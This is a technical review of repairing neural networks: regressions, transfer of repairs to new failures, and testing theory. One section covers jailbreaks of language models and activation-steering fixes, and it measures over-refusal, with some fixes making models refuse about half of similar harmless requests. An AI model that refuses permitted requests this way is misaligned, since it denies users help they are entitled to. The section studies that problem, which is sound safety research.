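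Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu later tried to repair a network without causing any regressions. Their car image classifier had no saved training history, so they compared weights on failures and correct inputs instead. In some runs, a single regression in the sample of correct inputs reduced a candidate repair's score to zero. They tried 66 settings, ten times each, and found repairs without regressions on the test images for cars seen from the front or back, but not for partly hidden cars. Requiring no regressions in either the training or the test data left very few repairs, typically zero or one, and some settings returned almost the original weights. They had also searched for good settings by hand, so the absence of regressions on those test images is weaker evidence that the repairs would cause none on new images.

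Nakagawa and colleagues found that doubling the sample of correct inputs from 500 to 1,000 counterintuitively led to more regressions. They attribute this to the fitness function, which uses the share of correct inputs preserved, so each regression lowers the fitness score by half as much when the sample is twice as large.

### Penalising new errors during training

Methods that train the whole network can discourage regressions through the loss. Yan and colleagues call this positive-congruent training. Their version, focal distillation, minimises

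$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_i \big[a + b\cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{old network right on } x_i)\big]\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|z_{\text{new}}(x_i) - z_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

L is the ordinary loss, and z_old and z_new are the old and new networks' lists of class scores. The second term penalises differences between the two lists. The bracket equals a + b on images that the old network classified correctly and only a on the rest, so the new network's scores can change more where the old network was wrong.

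ResNet-18 was trained twice on ImageNet, and the first network was used as the old one. The regressions in the table are percentages of all test images, so they are lower than break rates.

| Training of the new network | Regressions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.44 | 30.29 |
| Extra weight on images the old network got right | 5.72 | 29.34 |
| Penalty only on those images (a = 0, b = 1) | 5.25 | 31.52 |
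| Same penalty on every image (a = 1, b = 0) | 3.90 | 31.12 |
| Focal distillation (a = 1, b = 5) | 2.35 | 30.47 |

Focal distillation cut regressions by almost two thirds, lowering the break rate from about 9.2% to 3.4%, and raised the error rate by only 0.18 points. Penalising departures from the old network only where it was right works much less well. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images to reproduce its correct answers. Too strong a penalty increases regressions, which rose to 6.94% at b = 20.

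In that experiment the new network had nothing to improve on. A better test is the upgrade from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, where the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85% without a penalty and to 26.53% with one. Regressions were 4.89% without the penalty and 2.92% with it, so the upgrade must have corrected about 9.3% of all images without the penalty and 6.6% with it. The penalty prevented about two points of regressions, but also 2.7 points of corrections. Because a is not zero, the penalty also pulls the network towards its old wrong answers on the repair set, so a repair could face the same problem. A developer could presumably switch the penalty off for those images.

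Starting from the old weights doesn't remove the need for a penalty. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the old network on new data, it still produced regressions, and focal distillation reduced them.

Some repairs have to add a class, as with the gaze-detection network that had no class for eyes looking straight ahead. This is harder because more classes share the same space, which shrinks the margins between them. Ricci and colleagues add a constant to the new classes' scores during training and remove it afterwards. Training therefore has to separate the old classes from the new ones by a wider margin, and more of that margin remains once the constant is removed. The network also learns from two others, the old network and one trained normally on all the classes. On ImageNet, the method reduced regressions on the old classes from 9.15% to 6.09%, compared with 8.09% for a version of focal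 distillation, and left the overall error rate about the same.

### Predicting what a repair will break

If regressions mostly occur on inputs with small margins, a developer should be able to predict them from the original network's outputs. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, using nine Arachne patches, three for each of three datasets. They recorded four numbers for every test image: how evenly the network spread its probability over the classes, the gap between its top two classes, the probability it gave the right class, and the loss. They trained simple classifiers on these numbers to predict which correct answers a patch would break and which failures it would fix.

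The predictors' average ROC-AUC was 0.931 for breaks and 0.768 for repairs, where guessing gives 0.5. For breaks, ROC-AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen broken input above a randomly chosen intact one. The inputs that broke tended to be ambiguous, which supports NeuRecover's choice to protect high-loss inputs. Inputs that the network got confidently wrong tended to stay wrong after repair.

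The predictors' scores come from data with equal numbers of broken and intact inputs, but real repairs break far fewer than half. The predictors identified 91% of the broken inputs and wrongly flagged about 16% of the intact ones. If a patch broke 100 of 10,000 correct inputs, they would flag 91 of those 100 along with about 1,600 intact ones, so only one flag in 19 would be right. Retesting only the flagged inputs would still find nine tenths of the regressions while checking a sixth of the images. However, all the images would need labels, because two of the four numbers the predictors use depend on the right answer.

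In a follow-up study, *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues (2025) tested four repair methods on ten datasets and used predictions of repairs and breaks to choose a method before running any. The choice met the developer's stated needs in 16 of 24 cases and reduced the time needed by 16% on average.

### Damage close to the repaired failure

A general test can miss regressions concentrated near the failure. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this for language models in *PatchBench*. The failures they used are jailbreaks, prompts that get a harmful answer from a model that should refuse. They collected 400 from eight open models and confirmed each by hand.

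The fixes they tested leave the weights alone. They change the model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers while it processes a prompt. The simplest method, AST, adds a fixed vector associated with refusing:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, r$$

Here h is a layer's activity, r is the refusal vector and α sets the strength. CAST adds the vector only when the activity resembles the activity that harmful prompts produce. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the change in activity for each prompt.

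For each failure, a language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful request but reword, translate or misspell it. Five are harmless requests with the same structure, and five are harmless requests that reuse the harmful words. Two scores summarise the results:

- The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score (HNCS) is the percentage of refusals on the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants.
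- The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score (BNPS) is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that the model does not refuse.

The table averages over four models with 50 failures each. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam often used to check general ability.

| Method | HNCS | BNPS | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 98.4 | |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | −6.0 |
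| AST | 90.2 | 51.5 | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 | −1.3 |

AST corrected the most harmful replies, but the models then refused about half of similar harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but lowered BNPS by 26 points, from 97.1 to 70.8. A developer who checked only a general test like MMLU would have missed this side effect.

No method was best everywhere. On the much larger Llama 4 Scout, AST preserved 94.5% of the harmless requests (BNPS) but scored only 62.5 on HNCS, while AlphaSteer preserved 74.8% and scored 79.7 on HNCS. BNPS may understate the damage, because it counts a request as preserved whenever the model doesn't refuse, even if the reply is worse than before.

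Canesse and colleagues' procedure would suit testing weight patches, although they did not test any. For example, an image classifier repaired to recognize stop signs in fog could be tested on other signs in fog and on stop signs in clear weather.

### Many repairs in a row

Small break rates can add up over repeated cycles of testing and fixing. If each repair breaks 0.5% of the inputs the network gets right at the time, and later repairs restore none of them, 20 repairs break about 9.5% of the inputs it got right at the start. Later repairs can also undo earlier ones. Ishikawa and Arcaini describe DistrRep, which avoids a sequence of repairs by computing a separate patch for each kind of error and then merging the patches. You et al. note that DistrRep gives priority to the riskier errors when merging.

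Most of the evidence on long sequences of repairs comes from model editing, which changes individual facts in a language model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that the model slowly lost earlier edits and other skills, then abruptly stopped working and could no longer be edited. In *O-Edit* (2024), two common methods, ROME and MEMIT, still worked after 200 edits but declined rapidly beyond 500. After 1,500 edits with MEMIT, the model Mistral-7B scored about 0.20 out of 1 on the edited facts and 0.05 on leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged.

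Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) later traced part of the collapse to the editing methods in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. The methods overfit each new fact, and the edited weights kept growing, so the edited layers came to dominate the output. The researchers then stopped each edit earlier and limited the growth, which let them make 10,000 edits without lowering the model's performance on other tasks.

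Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied editors that last for 20,000 edits in *More Edits, More Stable*. These editors rescale the gradients for each edit using a running mean and standard deviation from all the edits so far. Performance collapsed at once without this rescaling. When the editors used it, edits worked better if others had come before them, apparently because the running mean and standard deviation had become more accurate. Ma and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how slowly the gradients drift, that successive weight changes become nearly orthogonal. In the dog-score example, this corresponds to h_f · h being close to zero, so one change hardly affects what another corrected.

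Not every kind of model has shown this stability. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested sequences of edits on models that take both images and text. Accuracy declined with every method and had already dropped sharply after 50 edits. At the end of the sequence, the study compared how well the first and last quarters of the edits had been retained. With fine-tuning methods, the recent edits were retained much better than the early ones, so later changes had overwritten earlier ones. With another method, WISE, both quarters did equally badly, which suggests that the accumulated edits were interfering with one another. Developers of image classifiers could make the same comparison by keeping every repair set and rerunning them all after each new repair.

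## Whether repairs hold for failures the tests did not find

The main reason to repair a network is to improve its answers on untested inputs, since a lookup table could correct the failures already found. How much a repair helps with new failures depends on how closely they resemble the repair set. The table orders new failures by their distance from that set.

| Distance | What the new failures are | Experiment that measures it |
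|---|---|---|
| Same error | Other inputs that provoke the same mistake | Arachne, scored on cats called dogs in the unused half of the test set |
| Same generator | Other failures that the same tool or image filter produces | DeepRepair, scored on more images with the same corruption |
| Different generator | Failures from a tool that the repair did not use | DeepRepair and ArchRepair, scored on other corruptions |
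| In use | Failures that occur once people rely on the network | None, though DESIGNATE's test on real street photographs comes close |

The order is approximate. Two programs that draw fog may produce more similar failures than a single tool that both blurs and rotates images.

Most published repair rates measure the two nearest distances, because a researcher can get held-out failures simply by splitting one pool of failures in two. A typical case is Durán, Felderer and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, who retrained classifiers of traffic signs and landscapes. They made their failures with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises the loss:

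$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x; w), y)\big)$$

Their test set combined the original test images with a copy of each one perturbed with FGSM. A network that scores well on this set can classify FGSM-perturbed images but may still fail on other kinds of input.

Testing a larger distance requires a second generator. Suppose a developer repairs a network f with failures from generator A and checks the result on inputs from generator B. Call the repaired network f_A, and let f_B be the network the developer would have got by using B's failures for the repair. The share of the possible gain that carries over is

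$$\text{transfer}(A \to B) = \frac{\text{acc}_B(f_A) - \text{acc}_B(f)}{\text{acc}_B(f_B) - \text{acc}_B(f)}$$

where acc_B is accuracy on B's inputs. A transfer of 1 means that A's failures were as useful as B's own, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative value means that they did harm.

### Changing the generator between repair and check

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) changed the generator in both directions, using eight image classifiers and two very different tools.

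The tool DeepHunter changes an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or shifts, rotates, shears or rescales it, and uses coverage to guide its search. One coverage measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. It is based on code coverage, the share of a program that its tests run. Several test generators try to raise neuron coverage because higher coverage might expose more failures.

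The other tool, projected gradient descent (PGD), does not use coverage. It starts from a random point close to the image and repeats the FGSM step many times, bringing any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

The table shows how retraining on each tool's images changed accuracy, in percentage points. Ranges cover three networks each.

| Networks | Retrained on | Ordinary images | DeepHunter images | Under PGD attack |
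|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (3) | DeepHunter | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.1 to +2.4 | 0 |
| | PGD | −2.0 to −1.1 | +0.2 to +3.4 | +9.6 to +30.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | DeepHunter | −16.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| | PGD | −5.0 | −1.7 | +36.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | DeepHunter | training failed | | |
| | PGD | −5.0 | −1.4 | +39.7 |
| House numbers (3) | DeepHunter | +1.7 to +4.3 | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to +1.1 |
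| | PGD | −6.1 to −3.9 | −5.2 to −4.8 | +44.6 to +50.6 |

Retraining on DeepHunter images gave practically no protection against PGD. Transfer was at most about 2% on the seven networks where training worked. (VGG-16 ended up at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, which Yan, Tao and colleagues attribute to the large changes DeepHunter makes.)

In the other direction, PGD training improved accuracy on DeepHunter's coverage-guided images for all three digit networks, although the paper concludes that it cannot. The gains were roughly 140%, 50% and 20% of those from training on DeepHunter images, with the 140% coming from LeNet-1, the smallest of the three networks. On house numbers, accuracy on DeepHunter images fell by about five points, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by about as much. That loss may be a general effect of PGD training, which is known to reduce accuracy.

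The last two columns also measure different things. The DeepHunter column mixes old failures with images that never failed, because the original networks already classified between 57% and 90% of those images correctly. A PGD attack normally searches for a new failure near each image, using the repaired network. A network could correct every PGD failure in its repair set and still score 0%, because the attack finds another failure near each one. The zeros therefore show that PGD can still make the repaired network fail on every image tested. They don't show how many of the old PGD failures were repaired, and that rate might be well above zero.

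Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, replicated the study and again found that retraining on gradient-based inputs, from PGD or FGSM, did not repair the failures DeepHunter found. This also held when they restricted DeepHunter to differentiable transformations, which a gradient method could in principle imitate, so the failures do not seem to persist only because gradient methods cannot imitate DeepHunter's transformations. They report significance tests but no accuracies, so the replication supports the direction of the effect but does not show its size.

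There is also a theoretical reason to expect poor transfer. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that, in one simple classification task, robustness to small changes in every pixel does not carry over to rotations and shifts, or vice versa. The proof covers only that artificial task, but the two threats are close to those that PGD and DeepHunter represent.

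### What a correlation leaves out

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger experiment, which took more than 6,100 GPU hours. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods (FGSM, JSMA and C&W). They then retrained each network separately on each method's successful attacks, producing 75 retrained networks.

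They also measured robustness with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant, which don't depend on any one attack. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input must move before the network's answer can change. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Both cover small changes of any kind, including ones that none of the three attacks would produce, so using them is closer to testing with a different generator than with the same one. Neither is much use for predicting how the network will handle rain or rotation, which alter the pixels a great deal.

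For every retrained network, Dong and colleagues recorded how much coverage had risen with the new test cases and how much robustness had changed. They then computed Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of networks. A pair is concordant if the network with the larger rise in coverage also has the larger rise in robustness, and discordant if it has the smaller one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n networks,

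$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

No coverage measure correlated positively with either kind of robustness. The only significant correlation was negative, for one measure on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues conclude that retraining on test cases that raise coverage "does not necessarily improve the model robustness."

This is good evidence against using coverage to choose test cases, but much weaker evidence about retraining itself, because τ depends only on the order of the networks. Suppose coverage rises by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points on four networks, and robustness rises by 7, 5, 8 and 6. Three pairs are concordant and three discordant, so τ is 0, although retraining made every network more robust. If all 75 networks had improved by about the same amount, the correlation would be the same as in the paper. Counting how many of the 75 had a better CLEVER score after retraining than before would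 show directly whether retraining made them more robust.

The analysis could also have missed a modest relationship. With only 42 retrained networks for digits and 33 for CIFAR-10, τ has to exceed about 0.21 and 0.24 respectively to be significant at the 5% level. Those thresholds are for independent networks, but each set of three retrained networks came from the same original. Dong and colleagues also found that GoogLeNet networks often showed the opposite correlations from other designs, so pooling them may have cancelled out some real effects.

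They found that on CIFAR-10, the networks that best preserved the original's behaviour also tended to gain the most robustness, with a moderate correlation. This did not hold on digits. If the pattern is real, repairs with a low break rate may also generalize well more often than the trade-offs in single repairs suggest.

### Two kinds of noise that look alike to people

Image distortions allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can apply each one to the same photographs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of a ResNet-50 design from scratch, each on one kind of distortion, and tested every copy on all the kinds. The networks sorted photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as cat, chair and truck. The experiment addresses the same question about transfer, although the networks had not been repaired and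 their training images were not chosen because a network had failed on them.

Each network did much better than human observers on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, the training improved performance slightly in a few cases and worsened it in others.

The most striking case involved uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Both look like grain over the picture to a person, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

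Adding variety did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out only uniform noise or only salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight. On the noise they had not seen, they scored between 11% and 14%, where guessing gives 6.25% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Measured from chance, transfer was at most

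$$\frac{14 - 6.25}{70 - 6.25} \approx 12\%$$

The size of the network cannot explain this, since a single network had room to learn eight distortions at once.

One possible explanation is that the two kinds of noise need different corrections. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes most uniform noise and leaves the brightness about right. But suppose salt-and-pepper noise replaces half the pixels, black and white equally often. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), averaging then turns a bright area of 0.8 into 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 and a dark area of 0.2 into 0.35, which halves the contrast between them. A network that had learned to average would then have to classify low-contrast images of a kind it had never trained on. This is only an illustration, because Geirhos and colleagues did not examine what their networks had learned.

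Rusak and colleagues got a very different result two years later. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. This noise shifts each pixel by a random amount that is usually small. The network improved on many corruptions it had not trained on, enough to beat almost every earlier method on ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 or so corruptions applied to ImageNet photographs. The noise had to be the right strength, and Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues had also trained from scratch on distorted images instead of adjusting a network that already worked well on clean ones.

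Rusak and colleagues then turned the training into a cycle much like repeated testing and repair. A small generator network learns to produce the noise that most disrupts the classifier, the classifier trains on that noise, and the generator adapts to the changed classifier. Each batch contains 50% clean images, 30% with the generator's current noise and 20% with noise from its earlier versions, so that training on new noise doesn't undo earlier learning. They found it crucial to discard the generator at intervals and train a new one from scratch. Otherwise, the generator can get stuck on one kind of noise and miss the classifier's other weaknesses.

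The cycle further improved accuracy on ImageNet-C. The improvement was as large on corruptions such as blur and weather as on the noise categories. This is the strongest evidence here that training on generated failures can help with failures produced by other programs. The benefit is still limited by how closely those failures resemble the generated ones. When Rusak and colleagues let the generator produce small clumps of noise instead of independent specks, accuracy rose on snow, which looks similar.

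### What larger models and broader data have changed

Current image models train on billions of pictures from the web, which include many of the distortions that earlier researchers used to test models on unfamiliar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and compression. A modern model that copes with blur may have learned to generalize, or it may have seen plenty of blurred pictures in training. In the second case, broader training data has made blur familiar without making the model any better at handling distortions it has not seen.

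To separate the two, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that are rare on the web. They compared 58 models with 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. Models varied far more on these images than on ImageNet-C, and their accuracy fell faster as the distortion grew stronger, but the best model for each distortion generally matched or beat the best person. People did better in some conditions, including the strongest version of an effect that redraws the picture as bent vertical lines.

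That is a large change since 2018, when people did better than networks on nearly every distortion. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' performance, because it picks the best of 58 models separately for each distortion, and a developer has to deploy just one. It also doesn't show whether size or data caused the improvement, because the models with more weights usually had more training data too.

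Li and colleagues also tested whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified. They fine-tuned one large vision transformer, pretrained on about two billion web images, using more than 336,000 photographs altered with the same six distortions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures with matching colours | 45.2 | 80.6 |
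| Bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Digital glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers covering parts of the object | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Fine-tuning removed a net 57% to 89% of the errors on each distortion. Li and colleagues suspect it worked by teaching the model features specific to these distortions, and they don't recommend it as a way to make models robust. The error rate on undistorted pictures rose about fourfold, from 0.2% to 0.8%.

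This fine-tuning covered all six distortions at once, so it shows that a large model can learn to correct failures from the same generator very well. It leaves open whether training on five would help with the sixth. Testing this would be the natural way to repeat Geirhos and colleagues' experiment on a model of this size, and it would show whether broad training has improved the transfer of repairs or only the model's performance before repair.

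### A study in which everything improved together

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, report results that seem to contradict the findings that repairs failed to transfer. They trained YOLOv3, a neural network, on 10,000 photographs of crowds to draw boxes around the people in them, and set aside another 5,000 photographs for testing and repair.

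The test generator used by Pavlitskaya and colleagues altered the reserved photographs in one of two ways. Natural changes included adjusting brightness, contrast and sharpness, and flipping, shifting and cropping the image. The adversarial method, called Daedalus, makes the network draw a dense crowd of false boxes. An altered photograph counted as a failure if the network's score on it was at most 60% of its score on the original (30% in some runs). In most runs, the altered photograph also had to raise a measure of neuron coverage. The researchers then retrained the network with the failures added to its training data and tested it on separate photographs.

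The score is mean average precision (mAP), which rises as the network finds more of the people and draws fewer false boxes. The study reports relative changes, which its introduction wrongly calls percentage points. The approximate scores below, out of 100, are calculated from those changes and averaged over ten retrained networks of each type.

| Test photographs | Original | Retrained on natural changes | Retrained on adversarial images |
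|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.5 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| Corrupted (noise, blur, weather) | 25.3 | 34.7 | 34.4 |
| Adversarial | 28.7 | 46.2 | 47.2 |

Retraining on natural changes improved the score on adversarial photographs almost as much as retraining on adversarial photographs did. Retraining on adversarial photographs likewise improved the score on corruptions almost as much as retraining on natural changes did. Taken at face value, these results mean that each repair carried over almost fully to the other kind of failure.

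Using coverage to help select the failures made no useful difference. After retraining on natural changes, the networks' adversarial scores improved by an average of 60% with coverage and 63% without it. Improvements for individual networks ranged from 51% to 69%, so the three-point gap means little. This result is consistent with the findings of Dong and colleagues.

The improvement on unaltered photographs suggests that the other gains also came from training on more scenes. The retrained networks learned from scenes in the reserved 5,000 photographs that the original network had never trained on, and for natural changes, the generator also added the unaltered version of each failing photograph. More scenes of crowds should make a person detector better in general. Two very different sets of failures brought nearly the same gain on every test, which supports this explanation because the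 extra scenes were what they had in common. However, no control network was trained on the same extra scenes without the alterations.

Some of the gain goes beyond general improvement. Before retraining, the network's score on corrupted photographs was 58% of its score on unaltered ones, and afterwards it was about 63%. For adversarial photographs, the share rose from 66% to about 85%. But Pavlitskaya and colleagues made the adversarial photographs once, in advance, and did not make new ones to attack each retrained network. Adversarial images are often less effective against networks they were not made for. A new Daedalus attack on the retrained networks could have been far more successful, as PGD was in the experiments of Yan, Tao and colleagues.

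### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly each study checks the repair. A new attack on the repaired network searches for any remaining failure it can find, and one is usually enough to count against the repair. Testing on a fixed set of images measures only how many of them the network now gets right, so a network can do well on this test and still do badly under a new attack.

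The causes of the failures matter as well. Let q_B(c) be the share of generator B's failures that come from cause c, and let r(c) be the share of failures from that cause that the repair fixes. If r(c) is the same whichever generator produces the failure, then

$$\text{repair rate}(B) = \sum_c q_B(c)\, r(c)$$

Suppose a repair fixes 80% of failures due to low contrast and 5% of those due to unusual angles, and two generators find only these two kinds of failure. If 90% of generator A's failures are due to low contrast, the repair fixes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5% of them. If only 20% of generator B's failures are due to low contrast, it fixes 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. The repair fixes a smaller share of B's failures because most of them are due to unusual angles, not because it overfitted to A's images.

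A single cause sometimes affects a very large part of a network's behavior. For example, the loops that GPT-6 Astra removed from Qwen3.5-0.8B had been harming both its mathematics and its instruction-following. Misreadings of one traffic sign at one angle affect much less. A developer who knows the cause of a failure can therefore better guess whether a repair will hold for failures the tests did not find than one who has only a list of failing inputs.

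The formula fails when the network learns artifacts specific to one test generator. If a network learns to ignore one program's fog filter, the repair will fix a large share of the fog failures from that program but few from another, although a person would attribute both sets of failures to fog. The results on uniform and salt-and-pepper noise may be an extreme case of this.

Variety in the repair set makes this kind of shortcut harder, but the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) argues for varying the strength of the noise during training, because a network can memorise a fixed strength and then do poorly on other kinds of noise. However, Rusak and colleagues got their highest accuracy from Gaussian noise of a single, well-chosen strength. Geirhos and colleagues found that training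 on eight kinds of distortion did little to improve performance on the one they left out. A generator that kept adapting to the network's current weaknesses, by contrast, helped with corruptions in general. Variety seems to help when it covers weaknesses related to the new failures, and the number of distortions is a poor measure of that coverage.

The role of model capacity is harder to judge. PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy on all eight networks that Yan, Tao and colleagues tested, as one would expect if small networks had to lose some accuracy to become robust. But Geirhos and colleagues' networks had enough capacity for eight distortions and still failed on the ninth. More capacity lets a network hold more corrections at once, but it doesn't by itself supply corrections for failures that the repair set never represented. WEBench suggests the same for repairs that a language model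 writes, since Astra did much worse when the answer depended on unseen data.

### What a developer can expect at each distance

A repair usually holds for new inputs with the same error, as Arachne's patches did for the most frequent errors on CIFAR-10. A developer should expect the targeted error to become rarer, but also check the class on the other side of the decision boundary before judging the repair successful.

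Repairs also fix other failures from the same generator, but how many they fix depends heavily on how many examples the repair can use. DeepRepair fixed about twice as large a share of held-out failures with 1,000 examples as with 100. With hundreds of thousands of examples, fine-tuning removed more than half of the large vision transformer's errors on every distortion. These results come from different networks and tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to the effect of more examples. Repair does not always work this well. DeepHunter retraining removed a net 3% to 29% of the errors on DeepHunter's own images.

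It is safest to assume at first that a repair does nothing for failures found by a different generator. Transfer in the experiments ranges from below zero to more than 100%, and neither the number of failures nor their coverage predicts it. There is good reason to expect more transfer when the two generators expose the same cause, as with Gaussian noise of moderate strength and other mild corruptions. DeepRepair and ArchRepair also helped on corruptions they had not targeted, although much of that improvement may come from a general tolerance of altered images. A developer can measure transfer with little extra work by keeping one generator out of the repair and running it only afterwards. That generator should alter images differently from the others, since a second fog filter, for example, would test very little.

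No study has yet done all of the following: repaired a large current model, used failures from some test generators for the repair and failures from others to check it, compared the repair with training on an equal amount of ordinary new data, and run new attacks on the repaired network. Each of the studies above omits at least two of these.

No good experiment has tested whether repairs hold for failures in use. DESIGNATE's gains on real street photographs are encouraging, but those photographs came from a research dataset, and a deployed network also has to handle dirty lenses, new cameras and places the dataset does not cover. A proper test would record a deployed network's inputs and failures for several months, without using any of the failures for repair. Developers would then train two new versions, one on failures from a test generator and the other on the same number of ordinary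 new images, and run both on everything recorded. Comparing the two on the recorded failures would show how much automated testing had contributed. Developers would also count the new errors each version made on inputs the old network got right.

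## What test results can show after a repair

Even when a repair works on new failures, how often the network will fail in use may still be unknown. Developers need to estimate the failure rate over the operational distribution, and they can't do that from most of the test results they have at the end of a repair.

### Results that stop counting

Fixing the failures used to make a repair shows only that the method met its target, which a lookup table could also do. Fixing failures held out from the repair is better evidence, but only if they haven't influenced it. For example, if a developer tries dozens of settings and keeps the one that fixes the most held-out failures, the number it fixes is partly due to luck.

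Passes from before the repair lapse for a simpler reason: they belong to a network that no longer exists. REASSURE is an exception, because it leaves the output unchanged outside a known region, so old passes there still stand. With other methods, a developer can save part of the old evidence by comparing the two networks. The repaired network f′ can be wrong only where the old network f was wrong or where the two disagree, so

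$$P(f' \text{ wrong}) \le P(f \text{ wrong}) + P(f' \ne f)$$

Counting how often the original and repaired networks disagree requires no labels. If the original network fails on at most 1% of uses and the two disagree on 0.2%, the repaired network fails on at most 1.2%. This puts an upper limit on the damage a repair could have done, but it cannot show that the repair improved the network.

### Testing to find failures and testing to measure them

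Software engineers have long argued over two ways of testing. In debug testing, testers look for failures where they expect them. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real use. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares the two by how reliable a program is after its developers have fixed every failure the tests found.

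If Q(t) is the probability that input t occurs in use, the failure rate is the total probability of all the failing inputs:

$$\theta = \sum_{t\ \text{fails}} Q(t)$$

Frankl and colleagues group the failing inputs into failure regions, each of which a single fix removes. Region i has a failure rate q_i, the chance that a random use falls in it, and a detection rate d_i, the chance that one debug test does. A region survives only if all T tests miss it, so the expected failure rate after testing and fixing is

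$$\text{debug: } \sum_i q_i (1-d_i)^T \qquad\qquad \text{operational: } \sum_i q_i (1-q_i)^T$$

Debug testing works better than ordinary use if it finds every region more easily, but worse if its detection rates are high only for regions that hardly matter in use. Frankl and colleagues call the second case the "debugger's nightmare", in which the team keeps finding and fixing failures but the program hardly improves.

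Good intuition about where failures lie isn't always enough to avoid this problem. In one of their examples, a program fails on 1.5% of uses. One large failure region accounts for 1.0% of uses, and five small ones account for 0.1% each. To reduce the failure rate to 1.0%, the developers must find either the large region or all five small ones. They have six tests. The debug tester aims one test at each region, with a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

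| Testing method | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching 1.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 9% | 6% |
| Debug, certain to hit each small region | 100% | 100% |
| Debug, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 18% |
| Debug, 50% chance for each small region | 97% | 4% |

In the last row, the debug tester almost always finds something but reaches the target less often than someone drawing inputs at random. The debug tester's average failure rate is still lower (1.24% against 1.44%), so the choice depends on whether the developers care about the average or the target. Frankl and colleagues also cite preliminary results in which debug testers who do better on average get more variable results, and so more often deliver a program with an unacceptable failure rate. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) continues the comparison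 for programs of varying quality.

The formulas give overly optimistic results for neural networks. Frankl and colleagues count a change as a fix only if it adds no new failures, and they admit that real changes to programs don't always meet this condition. Most weight patches add many new failures.

### Five hundred failures that hardly matter

Test generators for neural networks are debug testers, meaning that they search for failures rather than sample normal use. They can therefore find many failures whose repair barely makes the network more reliable. Suppose a network fails on 1% of uses, and a tool finds 500 failures that all come from one situation, such as a particular road sign seen through a particular kind of glare. If that situation occurs once in a million uses, a repair that corrects it perfectly and breaks nothing lowers the failure rate to 0.9999% at best.

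The old network failed about 10,000 times in a million uses. At most one of those failures came from the repaired situation, so the new network fails about 9,999 times. The failure rate fell from 1% to 0.9999%, but the developer can truthfully report a repair rate of 100% on 500 failures and on any number of held-out ones.

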